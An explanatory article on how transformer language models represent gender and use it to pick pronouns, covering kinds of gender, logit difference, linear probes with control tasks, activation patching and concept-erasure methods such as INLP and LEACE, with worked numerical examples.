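# How language models represent gender internally and use it to choose pronouns

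## Kinds of gender in language, and how a transformer chooses a pronoun

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Given "Mary is nice, isn't", an English model will usually give "she" a much higher probability than "he". This preference has to come from the name, because the text contains no earlier pronoun and "is nice, isn't" would suit a man as well as a woman. The model must have derived information relevant to pronouns from "Mary", and that information must have reached the place where the model computes the next word. Where a model's weights are available, researchers can search for this information directly by recording every number the model computes along the way, changing some of them, and running the rest of the computation again.

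*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026), a set of test prompts about gender, includes this sentence and others that differ only in their subject: "the woman", "the sister", "the nurse". The expected pronoun is "she" every time, but for different reasons, and the pronoun alone doesn't show whether the model chose it in the same way each time.

### Four kinds of gender

"Sister" calls for "she" because being female is part of the word's meaning. This is lexical gender, which some papers, including *GKnow*, call factual gender. It is a property of the word, so it applies even when the word refers to no particular person. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé III, 2019), a study of how people and programs work out whom a pronoun refers to, gives the example "Every son loves his parents", where "son" takes "his".

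The word "nurse" doesn't specify a gender, so a reader who expects "she" after it is relying on a social expectation about who does that job. So is someone who hears "My cousin is a librarian" and pictures a woman. This is stereotypical gender, and it varies with time and place. It can't always be clearly separated from lexical gender, which is part of a word's meaning. Cao and Daumé III point out that "actress" is feminine by meaning, while "actor" may be masculine by meaning for some speakers and only by expectation for others. Anyone who builds a test set has to classify such words as one or the other.

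"Mary" has name gender, the gender statistically associated with a first name. Most texts use "she" for people called Mary, and a model trained on those texts can learn this pattern. But a particular Mary may go by "he", singular "they" or a newer pronoun such as "xe". Pronouns can also change with the setting: some men who perform drag go by "she" on stage and "he" off it. Cao and Daumé III warn that finding the pronoun that goes with a name in a text is a different task from finding out the person's gender. Veloso and Schütze follow earlier work in classing names with factual gender, but concede that an assumption based on a name can be wrong. So "he" after "Mary" is unexpected, but it is not a mistake about the meaning of a word, as "he" after "the sister" would normally be.

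People rely on names too. Cao and Daumé III asked crowdworkers which of two people a pronoun in a Wikipedia passage referred to, and hid one kind of clue at a time. Accuracy fell when they replaced each name with an initial and a surname. Replacing words like "mother" made no significant difference, perhaps because only about half of the passages contained such a word.

Grammatical gender, by contrast, is a class of nouns that determines the form of other words. The Italian for "the book" is "il libro", an example from *The Gender-GAP Pipeline* (2023), and the article is "il" because "libro" is a masculine noun, even though books are not male. French has two such classes, while some Bantu languages have dozens, according to *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021). English nouns are usually said to have no grammatical gender, though some linguists dispute this. But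 English does have a choice of third-person singular pronouns, so *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for annotating gender in translation, classifies it as a "pronominal gender" language, a term from the linguist Greville Corbett. An English pronoun agrees with the person it refers to or, where there is no particular person, with the meaning of the noun. A model therefore cannot choose "she" after "Mary" by matching word endings, as it sometimes could in Italian.

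### From "Mary" to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words; the tokeniser of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, splits "isn't" into "isn" and "'t". At each token's position, the model keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a fixed list the model learned for that token in training. Every layer then reads the vector and adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

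Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head copies information between positions. Working at one position, it gives a weight to that position and to each earlier one, with the weights adding up to 1. It then multiplies the vectors at those positions by a fixed matrix, sums them according to their weights, and adds the result to the stream at its own position:

output at position i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W · xⱼ

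Here xⱼ is the vector at position j, Aᵢⱼ is the weight the head gives it, and W is the head's matrix. Elhage and colleagues stress that the weights A, which determine where the head copies from, are separable from W, which determines what it copies. A head could therefore be very good at copying gender and still copy it from the wrong person.

The other component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately, using a large set of hidden units called neurons. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with an output vector for every token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

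The gender information therefore has to move from the name's position to the last position. When the model runs on "Mary is nice, isn't" and "John is nice, isn't", the last position starts with the same vector in both runs, the embedding of "'t". An MLP at that position gives the same output in both runs as long as its input is the same, so only an attention head can introduce a difference. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a "zero-layer" transformer, which has no attention and can only predict the next token from the current one. It would give "she" the same probability after both sentences.

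The argument doesn't show which route the information takes. A head at the last position may copy it straight from "Mary", or one head may first copy it to "is" or "nice" and a later head may pass it on from there. The argument also doesn't show when the model derives the gender from the name. An MLP at "Mary" may do this before any information moves, or a head may carry the name's identity to the last position, where an MLP derives the gender. All of these would produce "she", so only experiments on the model's interior can distinguish them.

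### The logit difference

Such experiments need a measure of how strongly the model leans towards one pronoun. The usual one is the logit difference, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends after comparing several:

logit difference = logit("she") − logit("he")

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only three tokens, and after "Mary is nice, isn't" its logits are 5 for "she", 3 for "he" and 1 for "it". The logit difference, "she" minus "he", is 2. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which gives 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, and divides each result by their sum, 171.2. The probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The ratio of "she" to "he" is e², or about 7.4, and adding other tokens to the vocabulary would not change it. If the logit difference is 0, the two pronouns are equally likely, and if it is negative, "he" is more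 likely.

Why not just use the probability of "she"? Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, answer that the residual stream is a sum. Each head and each MLP adds a vector to it, and apart from a rescaling step before the output each addition shifts the logit difference by its own amount. Probabilities do not behave like that. Suppose that some head always adds 2 to the logit of "she", while "he" stays at 3 and "it" at 1:

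| Logit of "she" before the head acts | Logit difference, before and after | Probability of "she", before and after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2, then 0 | 0.11, then 0.47 | 36 |
| 5 | 2, then 4 | 0.87, then 0.98 | 11 |
| 7 | 4, then 6 | 0.98, then 1.00 | 2 |

The head does the same thing in each row, but measuring its effect by probability would make it seem important in the first row and almost inactive in the last.

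The logit difference can still mislead. It rises both when the score for "she" goes up and when the score for "he" goes down, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual scores. They add that an intervention that only damages the model tends to even out its scores. With pronouns, a fall from 3 to 0.5 might therefore reflect only damage, but a change from 3 to −3 is hard to explain as damage. The logit difference also leaves out all answers except the two it compares. If an intervention makes "they" the most likely answer, the difference between "she" and "he" may hardly change, so Veloso and Schütze record the probability of a neutral third answer separately.

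### Encoded, tracked and used

A model *encodes* gender if an observer can predict gender from the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) better than a suitable control would allow. The standard tool for testing this is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property such as gender from activations.

The control matters because a probe can succeed for the wrong reason. The vector at "Mary" identifies the name, and a flexible probe could memorise which names are feminine during its training. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) raises the same worry about Othello-GPT, a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. A probe that had itself learned the rules could reconstruct the board from the moves, even if the model had never done so. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a paper about cause and effect, sets a stricter standard that also suits gender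 probes. A simple linear readout should give the right answer, it should give the opposite answer when one decisive detail of the text changes, and control readouts of the same shape should do no better than chance. For gender, the probe should answer "feminine" for Mary and "masculine" when John takes her place, and a random direction in the same vector space should fail at both. It also helps to test the probe on names that were not in its training data.

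A model *tracks* gender if it encodes it and keeps it attached to the right person or noun as the text goes on. A text needs at least two people for a model to mix them up. In *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) use short stories about two people. In one, an accountant's stomach was full after "her" big meal, and a taxpayer needed coffee because "their" day had started early. The story then returns to the accountant and leaves a gap for the pronoun. One sentence about the second person lowered the models' accuracy by 34 percentage points on average, although people almost never make mistakes on these texts. That result concerns only the models' answers. To show tracking inside a model, a probe at the later mention of the accountant should still return the accountant's pronoun after the taxpayer's sentence, and its answer should change if the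 two people's pronouns are swapped. Finding "feminine" somewhere in the activations is not enough. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar distinction between decoding a concept, such as "cat", and decoding a whole proposition, such as "the cat sat on the mat".

A model *uses* the gender it encodes if changing the encoded information changes the output in the predicted way. Probes cannot establish this, because probing gives only an upper bound on the information a model could be using, as *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions between what probes can decode and what affects the output, in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could decode the count from the object positions with high accuracy, but replacing the activations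 there no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer, although probes recovered little. These results show that the information encoded in a transformer can differ from the information it uses, but they don't show that this happens with gender in language models.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) makes the distinction part of a definition with three conditions. Part of a model represents a property if the activations carry information about it, the model uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent it. *Language Models as Models of Language* matches each condition with a kind of evidence. A successful probe supports the first, and a drop in performance after an intervention that reduces the information supports the second. The third needs a case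 where the model goes wrong and correcting the encoded property also corrects the answer. For instance, if a model writes "he" for an accountant whom the text has called "she", changing the encoded gender from masculine to feminine should correct the pronoun.

The two main interventions are ablation and activation patching. Ablation removes the contribution of a component or direction by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts. This may also disturb other information in the activations at "Mary", such as that the text is in English and that its subject is a single person. Activation patching is more selective. The researcher saves an activation from a run on "John is nice, isn't", copies it into the same place in a run on "Mary is nice, isn't", and measures the change in the logit difference. If the patch moves the model from "she" to "he", the activation carries something that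 differs between the two prompts and affects the pronoun. That could be the identity of the name rather than its gender, so a good check is to patch from "Susan", which changes the name but should leave "she" in place.

The direction of a patch also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that copying an activation from an intact run into an altered one shows whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from the altered run into the intact one shows whether it is necessary. When two heads can replace each other, either alone may be sufficient and neither necessary, so a researcher who copied only from the altered run into the intact one could miss both.

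A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is enough to produce most of the model's behaviour on a task. In GPT-2, for example, researchers have traced a circuit that runs from names to pronouns. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that it recovers on its own, and Veloso and Schütze look for the smallest circuits that recover at least 80 per cent. Many researchers claim only that their circuit is sufficient, not that it is the smallest possible, and the claim covers only the kind of prompt they tested. A circuit that explains how the model completes "Mary is nice, isn't" may fail when the sentence also mentions John.

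## Reading gender from a model's activations with probes

Encoding is the easiest of the three properties to test because a probe leaves the model unchanged. Probes can usually predict a name's gender from the model's activations. The strength of this evidence depends on what else the probe could have picked up and whether the model uses the information.

### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose a researcher has 400 first names, half of them given mostly to girls and half mostly to boys. The researcher puts each name into "[name] is nice, isn't", runs the model, and saves the residual stream at the name after one particular layer. This gives 400 vectors, each with a label: 1 for a feminine name and 0 for a masculine one. A linear probe turns a vector h into a probability:

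p(feminine | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The dot product w · h multiplies each coordinate of h by a weight and adds the results. The constant b shifts this total, and σ converts the shifted total to a probability between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 0.5. Training uses 300 of the names to find the w and b that minimise the average of −log p(correct label). The model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on the other 100 names and repeats the procedure at every layer.

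When a name spans several tokens, a probe's accuracy can depend on which token's activations it uses. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) probes models for facts about places and historical figures. Of the names it uses, 97 per cent take more than one token with the tokeniser of Pythia, a family of open research models. Before the first attention layer, the activations at the last token contain information about only the final piece of the name. If accuracy at that token rises over the early layers, the cause may be attention heads combining the pieces of the name rather than the model deriving its gender.

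Testing a probe on unseen names doesn't rule out every shortcut. Many feminine names in English end in "a", so a probe that had learned only this would do fairly well on names outside its training data. Running the same probe on the input embeddings, or on a copy of the model with random weights, shows how much the trained layers add.

### A gender direction from paired words

Another method needs no labelled names. It starts from pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and takes the difference between the two vectors in each pair. These differences don't all point the same way, because "mother" and "father" differ in more than gender. Principal component analysis finds the main axis they share. If dⱼ is the difference for pair j, the gender direction g is the vector u of length 1 that maximises

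Σⱼ (u · dⱼ)²

The dot product g · h then gives any word a position on this axis, and the researcher picks the sign so that feminine words score higher. Unlike a probe's w, which comes from names, g comes only from pronouns and nouns, so if g also separates "Mary" from "John", the model must represent name gender and lexical gender along partly the same axis.

An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, tried this on four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. They used nine word pairs and averaged each word's vector over 6,000 Wikipedia sentences. The main axis accounted for 32 to 42 per cent of the variation in the differences between paired words' vectors. For ten pairs of random words, tested in one of the models (Llama-3.1-8B), it accounted for 18 per cent.

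They then placed 470 first names in a fixed set of Wikipedia sentences and averaged each name's vectors. They used US Social Security records to find the share of each name's bearers who are female, and counted a name as feminine if that share was above half. The researchers trained classifiers on 70 per cent of the names and tested them on the rest. Some classifiers received the whole vector, some only the number g · h, and some only the vector's dot product with a random direction. The last two columns of the table show how strongly g · h and the model's own answer to "Is [name] male or female?" correlate with the share of female bearers. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none.

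| Model | Accuracy, whole vector | Accuracy, g · h | Accuracy, random direction | Correlation, g · h | Correlation, model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5% | 75.2% | 47.1% | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0% | 67.8% | 55.2% | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 56.0% | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7% | 70.6% | 55.6% | 0.44 | 0.85 |

Always answering "feminine" would score about 54 per cent, because 255 of the 470 names are labelled feminine, so g carries information about a name's gender. In OLMo and Phi, g alone predicted the label more accurately than the thousands of coordinates it was computed from, probably because a classifier with thousands of weights and only 329 training names also fits accidental patterns. The accuracies look modest partly because the list includes ambiguous names, and a name with 45 per cent female bearers gets the opposite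 label from one with 55 per cent.

Mistral's answers correlate with the population statistics at 0.91, but its position along g correlates with them only weakly. The model evidently has information about names that g doesn't capture, so a weak reading along one direction is poor evidence that a model lacks the information.

### How an occupation shifts the reading

An and colleagues next tested whether the reading at a name depends on the rest of the text. Their prompts stated an occupation and then asked about gender, as in "Jody is a nurse. Is Jody male or female?" They compared g · h at the first mention of the name, before the occupation, with g · h at the second, after it. The first mention is a baseline because attention covers only earlier text, so "nurse" can't affect it. They also ran the prompts with the neutral word "person" in place of the occupation.

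In all four models, stereotypically feminine occupations moved the later mention towards the feminine end of the axis relative to stereotypically masculine ones. The probability of the answer "female" shifted in the same way. Strongly gendered names moved less than ambiguous ones, except in OLMo. A probe at "Jody" therefore measures a mixture of the name's gender and the job's stereotypical gender, so researchers need a neutral context to measure name gender alone.

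In their last experiment, the researchers looked for a link with behaviour. They inserted each of the 470 names in turn into biographies that had no names or pronouns, then asked the models to guess each person's occupation. They used 270 biographies for each of 28 occupations, or about 3.5 million prompts per model. Llama recognised dietitians more often when the name was more feminine (a correlation of 0.68) and pastors less often (−0.55). Given one pastor's biography, about writing daily devotions for sports fans, it answered "pastor" for Luis, Logan and Jerre but "journalist" for Alejandra, Khadijah and Margarete.

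If the gender along g caused these differences, a name's position on the axis should predict how likely the model is to give the right occupation. An and colleagues used the rank correlation between the two as a measure of internal bias for each occupation. Across all 28 occupations, internal bias roughly matched the bias in the models' answers, with rank correlations of 0.61 in Llama, 0.76 in Mistral, 0.86 in OLMo and 0.90 in Phi. The match could be poor for single occupations. Llama's answers strongly favoured feminine names for nurses (0.66), but its internal bias was only 0.12. For accountants, its answers showed little bias (−0.10), but its internal bias was considerable (−0.42).

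Even a perfect match would not have shown that the encoded gender affects the guess. Replacing "Luis" with "Alejandra" changes the spelling, the length and how common the name is, along with its position on g, so the experiment shows only that the name affects the guess. To isolate the effect of the encoded gender, the researchers would have had to change g · h while keeping the name the same.

### Comparing layers

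Probe results by layer vary a great deal with the set-up. In their paper on *pyvene*, a software library for changing activations, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) used the template "[name] walked because", which Pythia-6.9B always completed with the expected pronoun. They trained a linear probe for gender at every layer and token position, and almost all the probes reached 100 per cent accuracy.

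Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, found a much weaker signal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 28 layers. They took requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, added "Sign off as [name]", and averaged the activations over the tokens of each prompt. The name-gender probe's accuracy was at chance, about 50 per cent, at layer 0, peaked at 71.7 per cent at layer 5, and stayed between 61 and 68 per cent in most later layers. Averaging is probably one reason the accuracy was low, since a single name contributes little to the mean of a long prompt.

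The probe's chance-level accuracy at layer 0 is hard to explain. A second probe, for whether the request used hedges like "maybe" and words like "we", also started at chance, then jumped to 96.2 per cent at layer 1. An average of the input embeddings should already show which words a prompt contains, so the sudden rise may reflect how the activations were prepared more than it reflects the model.

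A third pattern comes from encoders, transformers such as BERT that read a text in both directions. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, probed several of them for the gender of the person in a biography. They measured description length rather than accuracy, following *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Description length is the number of bits needed to send the gender labels to someone who already has the activations. Without a probe, each label takes one bit. With a probe that improves as labels arrive, later labels need fewer bits, so the total is smaller when gender is easier to learn from the activations. The gender signal weakened through most of the layers, at one point falling below the level in the same architecture with random weights, and was strongest in the last layer. The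 biographies could reveal gender in many ways, so this result isn't specific to names.

These studies report that gender appears at different layers, but their results were unlikely to match because they used different models, token positions and labels. Probing activations at the name, at the last token or averaged over a whole prompt measures different things.

### When the probe learns the task itself

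Wu and colleagues' template has only 57 names, 47 masculine and 10 feminine, so always answering "he" would be right for 82 per cent of them. A linear probe can also almost always separate 57 points in a space with thousands of dimensions, however someone labels them. If the test names also occur in the training data, 100 per cent accuracy would be unsurprising even with random labels.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned this worry into a measurement. A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. For names, the researcher could flip a coin for each one, so that Mary and David might get label 1 and Susan and John label 0. Then the same kind of probe trains on these labels. No linguistic pattern connects them, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. The difference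 between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still gives the same formula:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of 4.5. Although the two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, the second could have scored nearly as well by memorising.

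Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer may simply make it easier to identify the word. A peak in a gender probe's accuracy could have the same cause if the test names were also in the training data. Testing on unseen names rules this out, because the coin flip for Mary doesn't help the probe predict the one for Anna, and accuracy on the control task drops to chance.

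Some researchers object to how control tasks work. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, while a control task always gives it the same label. This makes the control an unnatural task, best solved by pure memorisation. The objection is weaker for name gender, because the real label is also fixed for each name. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can store the random labels. Its probe scored 74.5 per cent on a control task, although other tests had suggested that it was the most selective probe in the comparison.

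A control is most useful when it imitates the shortcut a researcher suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control therefore gives all activations at the same position the same random label. Similarly, if the first person mentioned in each test story is usually a woman, a gender probe that detects who was mentioned first will seem to detect gender.

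### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe can pass all of these controls and still detect information that has no effect on the model's output. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this using models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They kept only the training examples in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the decision. Probes still recovered tense from the sentence vectors with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Probe accuracy was almost the same for models trained on an equal amount of ordinary data.

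Much of this information came from pretrained word embeddings. When the researchers started from random embeddings instead, accuracy fell to between 61 and 63 per cent, still above chance. In an artificial version of the task, the model compared the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. Probes could still detect the "c" well above chance, and more easily when the model's vectors had more dimensions. These models were not transformers, but transformers also have large vectors, with plenty of room for information that a given task doesn't need.

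A toy model with two coordinates makes the problem concrete. Suppose that it represents each name by h₁ and h₂, and computes its logit difference, "she" minus "he", as 2 × h₂. The coordinate h₁ has no effect on the output. A probe with w = (4, 0) and b = 0 looks only at h₁:

| Name | h₁ | h₂ | Probe: probability of "feminine" | Logit difference | Model's pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 1 | 2 | 0.98 | 4 | she |
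| Susan | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 2 | she |
| Maxine | 1 | −1 | 0.98 | −2 | he |
| John | −1 | −2 | 0.02 | −4 | he |
| David | −1 | −1 | 0.02 | −2 | he |
| Joshua | −1 | 1 | 0.02 | 2 | she |

The probe classifies all six names correctly. Changing Mary's h₁ from 1 to −1 switches the probe's output to "masculine", but the logit difference is still 4 and the model still writes "she". Changing h₂ from 2 to −2 instead makes the model write "he", while the probe still gives "feminine". The unexpected pronouns for Maxine and Joshua hint that the model may not use h₁, because the probe gets these names right. But if h₂ were 1 for Maxine and −1 for Joshua, the model would give all six names the expected pronoun, matching the probe, and only changing h₁ would reveal that it doesn't affect the pronoun.

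A probe may find gender in a vector that can't affect the model's next word. In "Sarah walked because", the vector at "Sarah" after the last layer is one example, because no attention head remains to copy from it. Wu and colleagues compared their probes with a method that looks for a direction along which swapping values between a "John" run and a "Sarah" run also swaps the pronouns. This method found gender at fewer layers and positions than the probes did.

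Van Koevering and Field similarly infer that the network encodes the gender of a sign-off name without passing it on to the output. Probes could recover the name's gender from Llama, but it had no significant effect on the length, complexity or wording of the replies. This is weaker evidence than Wu and colleagues' swaps, because the reply measurements apparently come from GPT-4 rather than Llama, and they didn't include pronouns. A name could determine whether the model later writes "she" without changing the style of an email.

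### What probing is good for

Probing remains useful because a model can't use information that it doesn't have. Probes at successive layers and positions show where gender information is available in a simple form, and so where to try an intervention. One run per text is enough to record the activations at every layer and position, whereas patching them all takes a separate run for each combination of layer and position.

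This guidance is less helpful when probes succeed almost everywhere. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would give a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical one or "unknown". Most of the probes did well outside the earliest layers, even in layers whose attention heads showed little biased activity, so the probes alone could not have identified the heads that mattered. A failed linear probe also doesn't show that a model lacks gender information, since the model may store it in a form that no single weight vector can detect.

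Ravichander and colleagues note that probes are informative when another system uses a model's vectors, regardless of why the information is there. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar give the example of software that uses such vectors to match CVs with jobs. If gender is easy to read from the vectors, the software can pick it up even if the original model never used it. A probe also supplies the vector w, which later experiments can remove from the activations or add to them to see whether the pronoun changes.

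## Removing, flipping and adding a gender direction

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information along a gender direction, such as a probe's weight vector, by changing activations along that direction. The result depends on the kind of change and the direction chosen.

### Three ways to change an activation

Let v be an activation and d a direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product v · d gives the position of v along d. Each of these operations changes that position and leaves the rest of v alone:

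| Operation | Formula | Result for v = (2, 1), d = (0.6, 0.8) | Position along d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | v | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Removal | v − (v · d)d | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Reflection | v − 2(v · d)d | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 |
| Addition, with α = −3 | v + αd | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 |

Removal gives every activation the same position along d, so later layers can no longer use d to tell feminine inputs from masculine ones. Reflection changes the sign of the position, which swaps feminine and masculine inputs if one group is positive along d and the other negative. Addition, which researchers call steering, moves every activation by the same amount along d and so pushes all inputs towards one gender. The same arithmetic applies when d is a singular direction of a head's matrix (an axis along which the matrix stretches its input). Setting a neuron to zero is removal along that neuron's own axis.

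These formulas assume that the neutral position along d is 0, but it may not be. Suppose feminine names sit at 7 along d and masculine names at 3. Removal moves both to 0, a value the model may never produce for a name, and reflection moves them to −7 and −3. Measuring from the midpoint, m = 5, is safer. Removal then becomes v − (v · d − m)d, which puts both groups at 5, and reflection becomes v − 2(v · d − m)d, which swaps 7 and 3. Researchers often use the mean or median of the activations for m.

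### Choosing what to remove

Removing a probe's weight vector, the obvious choice for d, rarely removes all the gender information that a linear classifier can find. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore repeat the step, using a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear classifier to predict gender, remove its direction, and train a new classifier on what is left, continuing until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. They call gender "linearly guarded" at that point.

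Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, an older set of word vectors with one fixed vector per word. They used 7,500 words from each end of the "he"–"she" axis and 7,500 neutral ones. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating feminine from masculine words fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent. A small neural network trained on the altered vectors still reached 85.0 per cent, because INLP removes only the information that linear classifiers can use. Ravfogel and colleagues also warn that this protection applies to the dataset as a whole, so a classifier might still recover gender within a subset, such as nurses.

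Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, say INLP needs so many rounds because of how its classifier picks a direction. The usual classifier, a support vector machine, picks the direction with the widest gap between the two classes, so the words nearest the gap largely determine the direction. Suppose two feminine words sit at (1, 3) and (1, −1), and two masculine words at (−1, 1) and (−1, −3). The widest gap is along the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves the feminine words at 3 and −1 and the masculine words at 1 and −3, and a threshold of −2 still sorts three of the four correctly.

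Their alternative, mean projection, removes the direction from one class's mean to the other's. In the example the means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the direction is the diagonal. Removing it moves the feminine words to (−1, 1) and (1, −1) and the masculine words to the same two points, so no classifier can separate them. On the GloVe vectors, mean projection needed one step, while INLP needed 10 to 15. INLP did better on some measures of bias, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvements by adding random projections after mean projection. Many of INLP's later directions may therefore have little to do with gender.

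RLACE, a later method from Ravfogel's group, also tries to remove a concept such as gender using few directions. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE as a game between a linear predictor, which is trained to recover the concept, and a projection of limited rank, which is trained to prevent this. With a rank limit of one, RLACE looks for the single direction whose removal leaves the best possible classifier with the worst performance. It searches for this direction by training the predictor and projection against each other, and different runs can produce different directions.

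LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) replaces the search with a formula. *LEACE* (2023) proves that activations linearly guard a concept exactly when every class has the same mean. One half of the proof starts from the fact that a linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score at the class mean. With a convex loss, such as the −log p used to train probes, the average loss over a class can't be lower than the loss at the average score. If the classes have the same mean, they also have the same average score, so the classifier can't achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores its input.

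Let δ be the difference between the feminine and masculine means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. For two classes, and if Σ has an inverse, the LEACE formula reduces to

r(v) = v − [c · (v − μ) / (c · δ)] δ, where c = Σ⁻¹δ

Like mean projection, LEACE moves each activation only along δ. In mean projection, the distance moved depends on the activation's component along δ, while in LEACE it depends on the component along c, which gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot for other reasons. *LEACE* proves that no other affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) makes the means equal with a smaller average squared change to the activations.

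*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank the two classes differently after erasure has made their means equal. Suppose that after erasure three feminine words have positions −1, −1 and 2 along some direction, and three masculine words are all at 0. Both means are 0, but the masculine word ranks higher in two thirds of the feminine-masculine pairs, and calling every word below −0.5 feminine and the rest masculine gets five of the six right. A transformer's later layers are also nonlinear, so they could in principle use information that remains after any of these methods.

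### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses grammatical properties to predict words. They used INLP to remove these properties from its last layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

Any edit can do harm, so they also removed the same number of random directions as a comparison. BERT's accuracy starts so high in the table because the words were visible to it.

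| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy: intact | Random directions removed | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |

Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property harmed the model's performance. For example, probes could easily detect where phrases start, but removing this information did no harm.

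A second control tests whether INLP also removes information that correlates with the property. The researchers gave BERT the correct label back as an extra input and retrained only its output layer. Word accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but reached only 73.8 per cent for syntactic relations. INLP had therefore removed other information about the words in the syntactic case, which is unsurprising because it had removed 738 directions.

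None of the six properties was gender, but the results include pronouns. When BERT had to fill in hidden words, removing part of speech cut its accuracy on pronouns from 70 to 33 per cent, while removing random directions cut it to 62 per cent. An equivalent test for gender would remove gender, count how often the model then picks "he" when "she" fits, and compare this with the count after removing random directions.

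Elazar and colleagues also found that later layers could often recover a property erased from an earlier one. When the words were visible and part of speech was erased from one of the first seven layers, probes at later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Later layers can apparently rebuild the property from traces that linear classifiers can't detect. *LEACE* addresses this with concept scrubbing, which applies the erasure formula at every layer in turn. If a model still writes "she" after gender is erased at only one layer, the next layer may have rebuilt it.

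### Removing one direction from GPT-2

The LessWrong post *A mystery about high dimensional concept encoding* describes an attempt to remove gender from GPT-2 with a single direction. The author intervened between layers 23 and 24 of the 48-layer version. A linear classifier distinguished sentences about women from sentences about men with 95 per cent accuracy. After the author moved every activation to the median along the classifier's direction, a newly trained classifier still reached 90 per cent, and GPT-2's text hardly changed. Using a direction from RLACE instead reduced a new classifier's accuracy to about 50 per cent, and GPT-2 sometimes wrote "she" where "he" was more appropriate.

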